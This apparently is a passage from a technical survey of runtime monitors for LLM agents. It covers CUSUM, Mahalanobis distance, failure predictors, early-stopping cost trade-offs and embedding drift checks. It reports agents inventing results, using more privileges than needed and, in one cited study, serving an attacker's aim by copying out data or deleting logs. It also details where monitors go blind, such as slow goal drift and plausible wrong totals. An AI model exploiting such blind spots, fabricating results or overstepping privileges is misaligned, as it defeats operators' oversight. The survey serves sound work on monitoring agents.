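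Dubey instead sets the threshold using a separate set of healthy runs. The monitor records the highest sum each of these runs reaches, then chooses a threshold that only a certain share of them, such as 5%, exceed. A run much longer than those in the set has more opportunities to exceed the threshold by chance.

Dubey also keeps a separate sum for each channel and compares the highest one with the threshold, because a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers could otherwise go unnoticed among the other 39. In simulated tests, the separate sums mattered more than the choice of predictor. A conventional recurrent network with the same per-channel sums did better than the echo-state network.

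Because CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per step, it gives the same result however long the steps take. Some monitors instead let their running total fade over time, with a half-life in seconds. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 recorded debugging runs through a monitor of this kind with a half-life of 150 seconds. With no time between steps, the monitor crossed its threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it almost continuously. With 60 seconds or more between steps, it never reached the threshold. A CUSUM over the same tool errors fired at the same steps at every speed.

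The CUSUM's alarms can still be wrong. In this test it had an allowance of 0.1 errors per step, so its sum tended to grow in any run where more than 10% of actions failed. Error rates in the 20 runs went up to 64%. Someone has to find out the agent's normal error rate.

### Distance without memory

The main alternative in Dubey's tests is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far one step is from the average healthy step. It takes into account how much each number usually varies and which numbers usually move together. For a step's telemetry *x*, the healthy average μ and the healthy covariance matrix Σ:

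*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

For example, long outputs usually take longer to produce. Suppose output length and time have a correlation of 0.8 in healthy runs. A step that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A step with equally long output that took two standard deviations less time than average has a distance of 6.3, because that combination is rare.

The distance depends only on the current step. In the steady example above, the eighth step would get the same score as the first, so a threshold high enough to ignore the first would miss the whole change. But the distance can trigger an alarm after one very unusual step, while CUSUM may need several steps.

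Accumulating evidence also helps within a single model output. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a learned form of CUSUM to find where a model starts inventing content. At the same false-alarm rate, this method took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a method that scores each token separately.

### Speed and detection in Dubey's tests

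Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, including 770 in which live agents used real tools. The agents ran on three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are older than today's leading models.

Scoring a step took about 200 microseconds. Producing the telemetry took a median of 674 microseconds for the largest version of the vector, which has 60 numbers, and more than about a millisecond for one step in twenty. The typical total of about 0.9 milliseconds would add less than a tenth of a percent to the median step in Modgil's small coding agent, which took 1.53 seconds.

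In most tests Dubey planted a failure at a known step, for example by making a tool return errors. Detection varied widely between datasets:

| Planted failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 48% to 100% |
| Chain of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed tool result | 5% to 50% |
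| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour, but like Solomon and colleagues' activity features, it often misses false content that does not change that behaviour.

To catch more of these cases, Dubey added nine measures of each tool result, such as whether it is valid JSON and whether it shares words with the query. The best way of adding them raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% of runs, and of the behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. The extra measures made no difference where the corruption left the logged text unchanged.

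Removing the token-uncertainty channel had practically no effect on AUROC, so the monitor also works with providers that do not reveal token probabilities.

### How many steps remain after the failure begins

CUSUM accumulates evidence over time, so its advantage depends on how long a run continues after something goes wrong. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with Mahalanobis distance on 1,002 runs with planted failures. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps remained after the failure, 14 points higher when four to eight remained, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained.

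The same effect explains most of the difference in detection rates between two models on one long research task. The monitor caught 57% of failures with Qwen2.5-7B and 38% with Gemini. However, Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure began, while Qwen runs ended after eight. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left after the failure began, the monitor caught 56% with Qwen and 53% with Gemini.

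Short runs can reverse the ranking of the two methods. On one dataset of short research tasks, a variant of Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.777 for the echo-state monitor. An operator could run both, since each catches failures the other misses. Of the 1,002 planted failures, both methods caught 372, the echo-state monitor alone caught 273, and Mahalanobis distance alone caught 57. Combining them gave the best average AUROC over eight datasets, but on seven of the eight it did no better than the stronger single method. The combination is a reasonable default when nobody knows how long runs will continue after a failure.

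Run length also explains the weak result on AFTraj-2K, the collection from another research group. The monitor ranked runs there fairly well but caught only 4.8% of failures. In about 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of onset, and the monitor detected none of those. Only 53 of the 771 failures had at least nine steps left after onset, and the monitor caught 51% of them, compared with 17% for Mahalanobis distance.

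Dubey's second external test used 604 runs from ATBench, a benchmark of agent safety. The monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It flagged 51% of those where the agent used more privileges than it needed and 4% of those where it gave inaccurate information.

### Simulated and live results

The study's most prominent figures, a recall of 71% and an AUROC of 0.872, come from a simulator rather than live agents. Dubey's abstract reports them in the same sentence as the 2,823 runs, but the body of the paper attributes both to the simulator. It generates telemetry without a language model, and Dubey designed the traces that each type of failure leaves in that telemetry. The test therefore measures whether the monitor can recover patterns that Dubey put there. Dubey does not base any claims about deployment on this test.

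| Data | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated telemetry | 0.872 | 71% |
| Live Gemini 2.5 Flash runs, planted failures | 0.794 | 38% |
| ATBench, unsafe runs | 0.779 | 31% |
| AFTraj-2K, failed runs | 0.745 | 5% |

Results with live agents also depend heavily on the model. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.885 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.556 on short research tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, which is little better than guessing.

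### Moving the monitor to another agent

The AUROC of 0.885 required fitting the monitor to healthy runs of the Llama agent. When Dubey fitted it to Qwen2.5-7B instead and used it on the Llama agent, AUROC fell to 0.527 and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. The tasks, tools and planted failures were the same, so the change of model was enough to make normal behaviour look abnormal.

A change outside the agent can have a similar effect. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested monitors on agent runs with simulated airline and shop customers. One monitor measured how far a run's text was from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did.

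Refitting takes seconds of computing time, but first the operator has to collect healthy runs with the same model, temperature, tools and typical response times. Dubey requires at least 15. A person or program must also decide which runs were healthy, although a few mistakes may be tolerable. Naagarajan and Streif's own detector, which reads the model's internals, remained useful when about 30% of the runs it treated as successful were really failures.

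Dubey's monitor ranked runs reasonably well on the two external collections without retraining. A transferred monitor can therefore work, but an operator cannot know in advance whether it will.

A monitor can take its baseline from the current run instead of from stored healthy runs. *SNAGLINE*, an open-source monitoring library, applies CUSUM to each tool's response time, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. By default, it needs five samples before it can raise an alarm, and it compares later calls with a fixed baseline. This approach suits a tool that slows down during the run, but a tool that is slow from the start will look normal. The library's standard set of detectors takes a median of about 2.4 microseconds per step.

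### Failures that look normal

Dubey's monitor detected abrupt changes of goal but missed slow ones. When an agent drifts from its task gradually, each step is predictable from the previous few, so the surprise stays low. CUSUM can add up small surprises only if they exceed the allowance on average. With an average surprise of 0.3 and an allowance of 0.5, the sum keeps falling back towards zero however long the drift lasts. Lowering the allowance would let the monitor detect smaller shifts, but the sum would also rise more often in healthy runs. In these tests, only a comparison of the run with its own earlier steps detected slow drift, and its signal was weak.

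Plausible wrong numbers, which no telemetry check can catch without an outside reference, cause no surprise either.

The monitor also did badly on failures that nobody had planted. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and got 11 failures. The agent stopped without finishing in seven of them, invented counts in three, and blended in unsupported material in one. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, and their AUROC on this set was between 0.31 and 0.42. A value below 0.5 means failing runs tended to score lower than healthy ones. Even after it was refitted at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs. The simple completion check caught all seven unfinished runs with no false alarms.

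Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate. Dubey planned a larger test of invented results, but its 55 runs produced only two such failures, and the minimum set beforehand was ten. Still, the natural failures were mostly omissions and inventions, whereas the monitor is best at detecting planted loops and chains of errors. High recall on planted failures is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will work on an agent whose failures are mostly of other kinds.

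### How little one run can reveal

Some declines leave no healthy period to use as a baseline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track budgets, stock and similar records over 100-turn conversations. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. For the one model with repeated answers to compare, answers to the same question became more alike as accuracy fell, so a monitor looking for increasingly erratic replies would have missed the decline.

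Şenol tested CUSUM and four other change detectors on measures of accuracy, consistency and coherence, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. Thresholds set on one model also worked poorly on others.

Part of the problem is that one conversation contains little data. Suppose a monitor averages right and wrong answers over a window of *W* turns in each of *m* conversations. If accuracy is *p*₀ before a change and *p*₁ after it, the smallest drop δ that a single check can reliably detect is approximately

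δ = (*z*_{1−α} σ₀ + *z*_β σ₁) / √(*mW*), where σᵢ = √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

Here α is the false-alarm rate, β is the required chance of detection, and *z_q* is the value below which a share *q* of a standard normal distribution lies. With 80% accuracy before the change, a window of 20 turns, α = 5% and β = 80%, accuracy in one conversation would have to fall by about 24 percentage points to be detected. Checking at every turn makes detection harder, because each check can raise another false alarm. In simulations, the detectors reached 80% detection from a single conversation only when accuracy fell by about 50 points. Combining 18 conversations lowered the required drop to 10 points.

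This calculation assumes that the monitor can check whether each answer is right, which a live monitor usually can't do. Telemetry can contain stronger signals than one right-or-wrong result per turn, but a small change in a noisy measure will still be hard to detect within one short run.

### Other monitors trained on healthy runs

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small recurrent network on 5,752 good sequences of agent actions. The network compresses a sequence into 128 numbers and then reconstructs the sequence from them. It also learns to place a task close to the sequences that belong to it. A sequence looks suspicious if the network reconstructs it badly or if it does not fit the task. To create test cases, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good sequences, such as closing the music app in the middle of a music task.

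On these cases, Trajectory Guard achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on another. It also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two external collections, but those contained no healthy runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Scoring took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. That is faster than the fastest model judge in the comparison, which took 557 milliseconds, but much slower than Dubey's monitor. F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with eleven or more. The network trained only on good sequences, but Advani chose the alarm threshold using synthetic failures, so the complete system was not fitted to healthy runs alone.

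Naagarajan and Streif tested their detector against very simple alternatives. It measures how far the model's internal state at each step is from the average in successful runs, and scores the run by the largest distance. On 660 customer-service runs it had an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps gave 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer, and the text-distance monitor gave only 0.551. A more complex monitor should at least outperform a step count.

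With a 10% false-alarm rate, a quarter of this detector's alarms would be right if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% would be if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also train their system only on successful runs, and 100 were enough. The system looks for the steps that caused a failure in a run known to have failed. It expresses each step's position as a fraction of the run's length, so it cannot work the same way on a run still in progress. It also needs a model's internal states.

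### Recomputing the answer

For some tasks, software can check the result directly. Dubey's agents had to fetch figures with tools and report a total. One check recomputed the total from the results the agent had actually received, and another checked whether the agent had made the required tool calls.

In an invented example, an agent must add up three invoices for €120, €85 and €60. If it fetches all three and reports €275, the first check detects the error, because the correct total is €265. If it fetches only the first two and reports €205, the total matches the results it received, so only the second check detects the missing invoice. If the tool returns €90 for the €60 invoice and the agent reports €295, both checks pass even though the total is wrong.

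Dubey compared the checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs:

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

The biggest difference is in false alarms. A healthy run that is unusually slow or wordy may set off the monitor, but its total still matches its inputs, so it passes the checks. The checks also need no threshold or set of healthy runs. They worked unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on ten healthy runs.

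Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the first set of runs, so they may have fit that set too well. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures by total alone and 93% with required calls, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. Having no false alarms in 127 healthy runs across both sets does not prove that the rate is zero. Şenol gives a formula for the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* runs without a false alarm, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 2.3% here.

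These results depend on someone knowing which calls the task needs and how to calculate the right answer from the tool results. That is realistic for invoices, refunds and routine reports. A request to find out why customers are leaving has no formula for the right answer, and an agent could reasonably investigate it through many different sets of calls.

The third check in the study, a result-shape check, needs less knowledge of the task. It produced no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs with corrupted content and 44% of looping runs, but none with any other type of planted failure. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the start of the failure.

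## Predicting failure before the run ends

A monitor fitted only to healthy runs can flag an unusual run, but its training data doesn't show whether unusual runs tend to fail. An operator who has also stored failed runs can train a monitor to estimate the chance that a run in progress will fail, which is called early failure prediction. If the estimate is accurate enough early in a run, the harness can stop runs that will probably fail and save the rest of their cost.

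Predicting failure is different from detecting an error that has already happened. Suppose the README agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, then finds the correct file one step later and finishes the diagram. An error detector would be right to flag the failed step, but a failure predictor that flagged the run would be wrong, because the run succeeded. A predictor can also correctly flag a run before any error occurs, for example because the agent nearly always fails on projects of this kind.

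### One label for a whole run

Many tasks end with a test that records success or failure, so labels for whole runs are easy to get. The simplest training method takes every prefix of each stored run and labels it with the run's final result. A failed run of 20 steps becomes 20 examples of failure. The model outputs a failure probability *p* for each prefix, and training minimises −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), where *y* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

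Often, nothing has gone wrong yet in the early steps of a run that later fails. Suppose 100 stored runs all begin by reading the README, and 40 of them later fail. That first step is then labeled a failure 40 times and a success 60 times, so the model's best output for it is 0.4, which is a correct forecast but only the overall failure rate. If 60 runs had failed, the model would give the same harmless step a score of 0.6, and an alarm threshold of 0.5 would stop every run.

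Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tried labels that change partway through a failed run. A model judge identifies the key step, the first critical error that is associated with the failure and never corrected. Earlier prefixes are labeled on track and later ones failing. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and it was still stuck in the form at the 30-step limit. Labels based only on the run's outcome would also mark steps 1 to 7 as failing. In 80% of 150 failed runs, the judge's choice was within one step of a human's.

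The tests covered five models on two sets of website tasks, WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web. At an alarm level of 0.5, monitors trained on outcome labels stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on key-step labels stopped about 28%. Part of this drop occurs simply because key-step labels mark fewer prefixes as failing, which lowers the monitors' scores. An operator could also reduce false stops by raising the alarm level.

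A more informative measure is how many failing runs the monitor stops at or after their key step when it may stop only a fixed share of successful runs. A monitor that used only counts and rates from the log, such as repeated actions and errors, caught 19% of failing runs when it could stop 5% of successful ones, and 43% when it could stop 20%. Pan and colleagues also asked the agent for its next action ten times at each step and measured how much the answers varied. Adding this measurement changed the results to 20% and 41%, so the extra queries made little difference here. Because a monitor trained on key-step labels learns to recognise an uncorrected error, the result is closer to error detection than to forecasting.

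### PrefixGuard step by step

*PrefixGuard* keeps outcome labels but lets the operator choose how far back from the end of the run they apply. It first turns raw logs into records with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Using twelve sample steps per benchmark, a language model proposes which part of the log belongs in which field. The mapping then stays fixed, so scoring a live step needs no language model.

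The software converts each record into 4,096 numbers based on its words and word pairs, giving less weight to common ones. A small neural network then sorts the step into one of 16 event types, or 32 for the largest benchmark. The network learns the types itself, grouping steps in whatever way helps predict failure, so two different actions can share a type.

A second network, a gated recurrent unit, processes the events in order. After each step, it updates a memory of 16 or 32 numbers and then outputs a risk between 0 and 1. Because the memory depends on earlier events, the same event can raise the risk in one run and not in another. The computation per step stays constant as the run gets longer.

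For a run of *T* steps and a warning horizon *H*, the training label at step *t* is

*p_t* = 1 if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

With *H* = 3, a failed 20-step run counts as failing only at steps 17 to 20. With *H* = ∞, every prefix of a failed run counts as failing, as in the simple method.

Like Dubey's monitor, PrefixGuard bases its alarm level on the highest score reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. It sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest and places the alarm level just above score number ⌈0.9(*n* + 1)⌉. On WebArena, *n* was 136, so the alarm level was just above the 124th score, and at most 12 of these runs would have set off the alarm. If future successful runs resemble those in the set, this method raises false alarms on at most 10% of them on average.

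The evaluation used about 62,000 stored runs by 17 agent programs and 39 models. In the table, "lead" is the share of a failing run that remained when the first alarm was raised. It is averaged over all failing runs, counting those that raised no alarm as zero. False-alarm rates were between 7% and 12%.

| Benchmark | Recall, *H* = 3 | Lead, *H* = 3 | Recall, *H* = ∞ | Lead, *H* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
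| WebArena (website tasks) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

High recall is of little use if the alarm comes at the last moment. A simple anomaly detector in the same tests caught every failing run on the other three benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left. WebArena runs average nine steps, so a 4% lead there is less than one step.

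With *H* = ∞ the alarms come much earlier. But every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks for 34,397 runs. The monitor may have learned to recognise tasks that agents usually fail, and could then raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. That would still help an operator whose agents repeat the same tasks, but the evaluation did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

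Some alarms match visible problems in the run. In a 20-step phone-support run, a monitor with *H* = 3 raised its first alarm at step 13. The agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode from 2G, and eventually handed the case over unresolved.

### What a stopped run saves and what it loses

A false warning wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a false stop turns a success into a failure. In an invented example, 60 of 100 runs would succeed at a cost of $1 each, and 40 would fail at $2 each because failing runs are longer. A monitor stops 16 of the runs that would have failed and 3 that would have succeeded.

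| | No monitor | Stops halfway | Stops at 90% of the run | Stops halfway, expensive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of runs | $140.00 | $122.50 | $136.50 | $122.50 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $14.00 |
| Successes | 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Cost per success | $2.33 | $2.17 | $2.41 | $2.39 |

Stopping halfway saves $1 on each run that would have failed and 50 cents on each that would have succeeded, or $17.50 in total. Making the same decisions at 90% of the run saves only $3.50, which doesn't make up for losing three successful runs.

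Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general rule. Let *g* be the share of running costs that the monitor avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and *r* the share of successes lost. The cost per retained success changes by a factor of

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

so it falls only if *g* > *m* + *r*. In the second column, 12.5% is more than 0.7% + 5%. In the third, *g* is only 2.5%, and in the fourth, *m* is 10%.

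This measure leaves out the value of a finished task. The halfway monitor saves $16.50 after its own cost and loses three successes, or $5.50 saved per lost success. If each finished task is worth $20 to the operator, the monitor leaves the operator $43.50 worse off. Stopping without a retry therefore suits an operator who has a fixed budget and plenty of other tasks to spend it on.

### StopLoss on coding agents

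Liang and colleagues tested their monitor on two agents, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents fixed problems in open-source Python projects from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Runs on SWE-bench Pro cost more.

At step 5 and every third step after, five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model receive the step number and the three latest actions with their results. Each copy estimates the probability that the answer is "ABORT" rather than "CONTINUE" or "DELIVER", and the harness stops the run if the average reaches the alarm threshold. The copies were trained on outcome labels from 4,867 other coding tasks. They generate no text, so a check costs about $0.00024.

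| Tasks and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

The third row shows why cost per success can mislead. The monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones and would leave the operator with 104 solved tasks instead of 144, yet cost per success fell by 24% because total spending fell by about 45%.

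The alarm level was meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but here it stopped 28%. Successful GPT-5.6 Luna runs were longer on Pro (a median of 16 steps, versus 13 on Verified), which gave the monitor more chances to stop them. The Pro tasks also come from only three projects. On Verified, the savings depended on very few runs. In a slightly larger set of GPT-5.6 Luna runs, the monitor correctly stopped eight, and three of those accounted for 66% of the money saved.

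A more accurate predictor can still raise costs if its checks are expensive. Claude Opus 5, judging the Sonnet runs on Verified, had an AUROC of 0.747 among windows at similar levels of spending, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. But its checks cost 45% as much as the agent and avoided only 16% of the agent's cost, so cost per success rose by 35%.

### AgentStop's cheap signals

Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, wanted a monitor light enough for agents that run on a laptop. For each step it uses three kinds of signal that the agent's model has already produced or that take little work to compute:

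- the ten lowest probabilities that the model gave to any token it wrote
- the number of tokens it wrote
- the overlap with the previous step, measured as the longest common sequence of tokens divided by the length of the previous step

The monitor estimates the probability of success from these values using a set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It makes one decision per run, after a fixed step. Each decision uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, while a failed run on the FRAMES questions wasted an average of 352 milliwatt-hours.

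The main agents used 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The monitor's AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.7 in the early steps, but that was enough to reduce wasted energy. This is the energy spent on failed runs, including runs that failed only because the monitor stopped them, so stopping runs too readily can increase it. While stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor cut wasted energy by just over 20% on FRAMES, whose questions require several documents, by 25% on the simpler SimpleQA questions, and by 18% to 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

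With a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, the predictions were no better than guessing. The low token probabilities that marked failing runs of the larger model were about as common in the small model's successful runs.

### Evidence that warning signs come late

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty can predict failure on long research tasks. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, used web search to answer questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers measured uncertainty using the models' stated confidence at every step and four measures computed from token probabilities.

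At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. An alarm triggered by confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of its alarms would have been right. Since 62% of runs failed, this would have been barely better than flagging every run.

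The likely reason is that research agents often change direction. One agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% once it combined the clues and found him. The low scores came during searches it soon abandoned. At least 87% of BrowseComp runs contained such a change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. Among the hardest questions, AUROC was 0.49 just before the last change and 0.74 five steps after it, so differences in question difficulty do not fully explain the pattern.

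The prompt's wording could also have mattered, because it asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not whether the run would succeed. But two other prompts, which asked about the final answer, gave the same pattern for the one model tested.

Li and colleagues also had a second model, GLM-5.1, look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. At the halfway point, this external monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. The agent's confidence does not capture some of the information available midway, but an AUROC of 0.680 is still weak grounds for stopping a run.

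*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines where evidence of failure appears in three sets of dialogues (customer support, appointment booking and requests for charity donations) and in agent runs on AppWorld and ALFWorld. Three model judges rated how relevant each turn of a failed run was to its failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. The judges saw the complete run, so their ratings show where a problem becomes visible in hindsight, and failure on a hard task may be predictable earlier.

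Their own monitor uses only outcome labels to learn which turns matter. For a finished run, it computes Σ π_*k* *s_k*, where *s_k* is the risk score of turn *k* and the weights π_*k* add up to 1. Training compares this sum with the outcome, so one bad turn can account for a failure while healthy turns get little weight. During a live run, another network estimates the weights from the prefix (the turns so far), and the monitor combines the result with an ordinary prefix score.

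With a simple alarm level, better use of the labels raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% in customer support. The gains were smaller for the agent monitors, from 75% to 77% on AppWorld and from 93% to 95% on ALFWorld. Each decision by the monitor took 34 to 112 milliseconds and cost less than 0.003 cents, while asking GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds and cost 1 to 3 cents.

### Which runs to stop early

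Early prediction seems to work better when an agent's actions have lasting effects. A research agent can easily drop a bad idea because a web search changes nothing, but a coding agent's edits and commands limit what it can do next. When Li and colleagues tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, stated confidence halfway through a run predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

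The best evidence for stopping early also comes from coding. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The monitor learned from the final outcomes and from tests of the unfinished code at intermediate steps. On SWE-bench Verified, with an alarm level meant to stop 5% of runs that would have succeeded, it saved 15% to 20% of tokens across four agents. For Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, which would lower the cost per success by about 16% before the cost of monitoring. A version of AgentStop that checked every step saved 12.5%, and a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half of the monitor's saving.

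Restarting stopped runs can recover some of the successes lost to false stops. Wang and colleagues restarted them with a fresh history and offered the agent its earlier code edits. With an alarm level meant to stop 25% of successful runs, the share of solved tasks rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without offering the edits gave 66.8%.

Operators with access to a model's internals may be able to stop failing runs even sooner. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a crafting game and a simulated shop. A simple classifier on the model's internal numbers reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 after the first round, when signals from behaviour alone were barely better than chance. Using it to stop runs early, with a target of keeping 95% of successes, saved 14% to 45% of generated tokens. The tasks were short and the models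 small, so the result may not carry over to long runs by stronger agents.

Early stopping is therefore reasonable for coding agents if the monitor does better than a step limit and the operator checks, on its own tasks, how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. PrefixGuard's long-horizon results support early warnings on tasks the monitor was trained on, but its short-horizon alarms on WebArena and SkillsBench come too late to save much. For web research, stated confidence is useful only at the end of the run, for deciding whether the harness should accept the answer or try again.

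## Checking meaning during a run: embeddings and model judges

An agent can do error-free work on the wrong task. Counters and rules often miss this because they do not compare the agent's work with the user's request, and a failure predictor compares the run only with past runs. Two kinds of live check can compare the work with the request. One uses embeddings to measure how close a step is to the request in meaning, and the other has a language model read the run and judge it.

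### Goal drift without a suspicious step

In the invented run below, a user writes, "Invoice 1042 charges the wrong VAT. Find out why and correct it." The last column shows a plausible embedding similarity between each step and that request.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Serves the request? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open invoice 1042 | VAT of 25% | Yes | 0.82 |
| 2 | Open the customer's record | Region code N4 | Yes | 0.41 |
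| 3 | Open the list of region codes | N4 has the wrong rate | Yes | 0.28 |
| 4 | Open invoice 1043 | VAT of 20% | Perhaps | 0.76 |
| 5 | Open invoice 1044 | VAT of 20%, discount of 35% | Perhaps | 0.74 |
| 6 | Search for invoices with large discounts | 61 invoices | No | 0.55 |
| 7 | Save a spreadsheet of large discounts | File saved | No | 0.37 |

Every call is new, valid and successful, so the counts of repeats and errors stay at zero. A rule requiring the agent to correct invoice 1042 would reveal the problem only when the agent tried to finish. Step 4 could be good practice, because other invoices might contain the same mistake. Whether step 6 is drift depends on the request and on what the agent has already found.

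*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested how much single steps reveal when an agent uses only ordinary system tools but some runs serve an attacker's aim, such as copying data out or deleting logs. The researchers used three models to compute nine measures of each step, covering the model's uncertainty, the consistency of meaning, and how well the step followed from the evidence. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.73, and one common measure of uncertainty stayed between 0.47 and 0.56.

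They then had a model score each finished run on whether the agent had stayed within its role, kept to its goal and relied on real evidence. Scoring each run by its worst step gave an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. This time the model had the whole run and also answered different questions, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

### Comparing each step with the request

An embedding check compares the direction of the request's embedding, *g*, with that of each step's embedding, *s*:

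similarity = (*g* · *s*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*s*‖)

This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The monitor embeds the request once, so each new step needs one run of a small embedding model and one short calculation, without rereading the prefix.

The invoice run shows the main weakness. Step 3 is essential but has the lowest similarity, because a list of region codes has little in common with a request about an invoice. A threshold low enough to accept step 3 would also accept both drifting steps. Averaging over several steps does not help here. Steps 1 to 3 average 0.50 and steps 5 to 7 average 0.55, so the drifting part looks slightly closer to the request than the useful part.

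A request usually names a result but not the steps to reach it. An operator can therefore add reference texts for expected subtasks, such as "look up the customer's tax region", and compare each step with the closest one. But someone has to know the subtasks in advance. If the agent writes the list and has drifted from the request, it may add its new aim.

*Black-box Persona Drift Detection for Production LLM Agents* (2026) describes Nautilus Compass, a drift detector by Chunxiao Wang of Yiluo Technology. The detector compares each prompt with a set of "anchor" texts about behaviour and takes a weighted average of the highest similarities, so a prompt can score highly without resembling every anchor. For example, if the similarities to five anchors are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average of the top two is 0.75, while the average of all five is 0.38.

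The developer's page for Nautilus Compass gives an AUROC of 0.92 on the examples used to develop it and 0.83 on held-out ones, which is the better guide to new sessions. At least 95% of checks finish within 50 milliseconds, fast enough to run on every prompt in Claude Code. However, the detector compares only the user's prompts with the anchors and doesn't check the agent's actions. It may detect a user's complaint that the agent has forgotten an instruction, but in the invoice run it would have only the first message to check.

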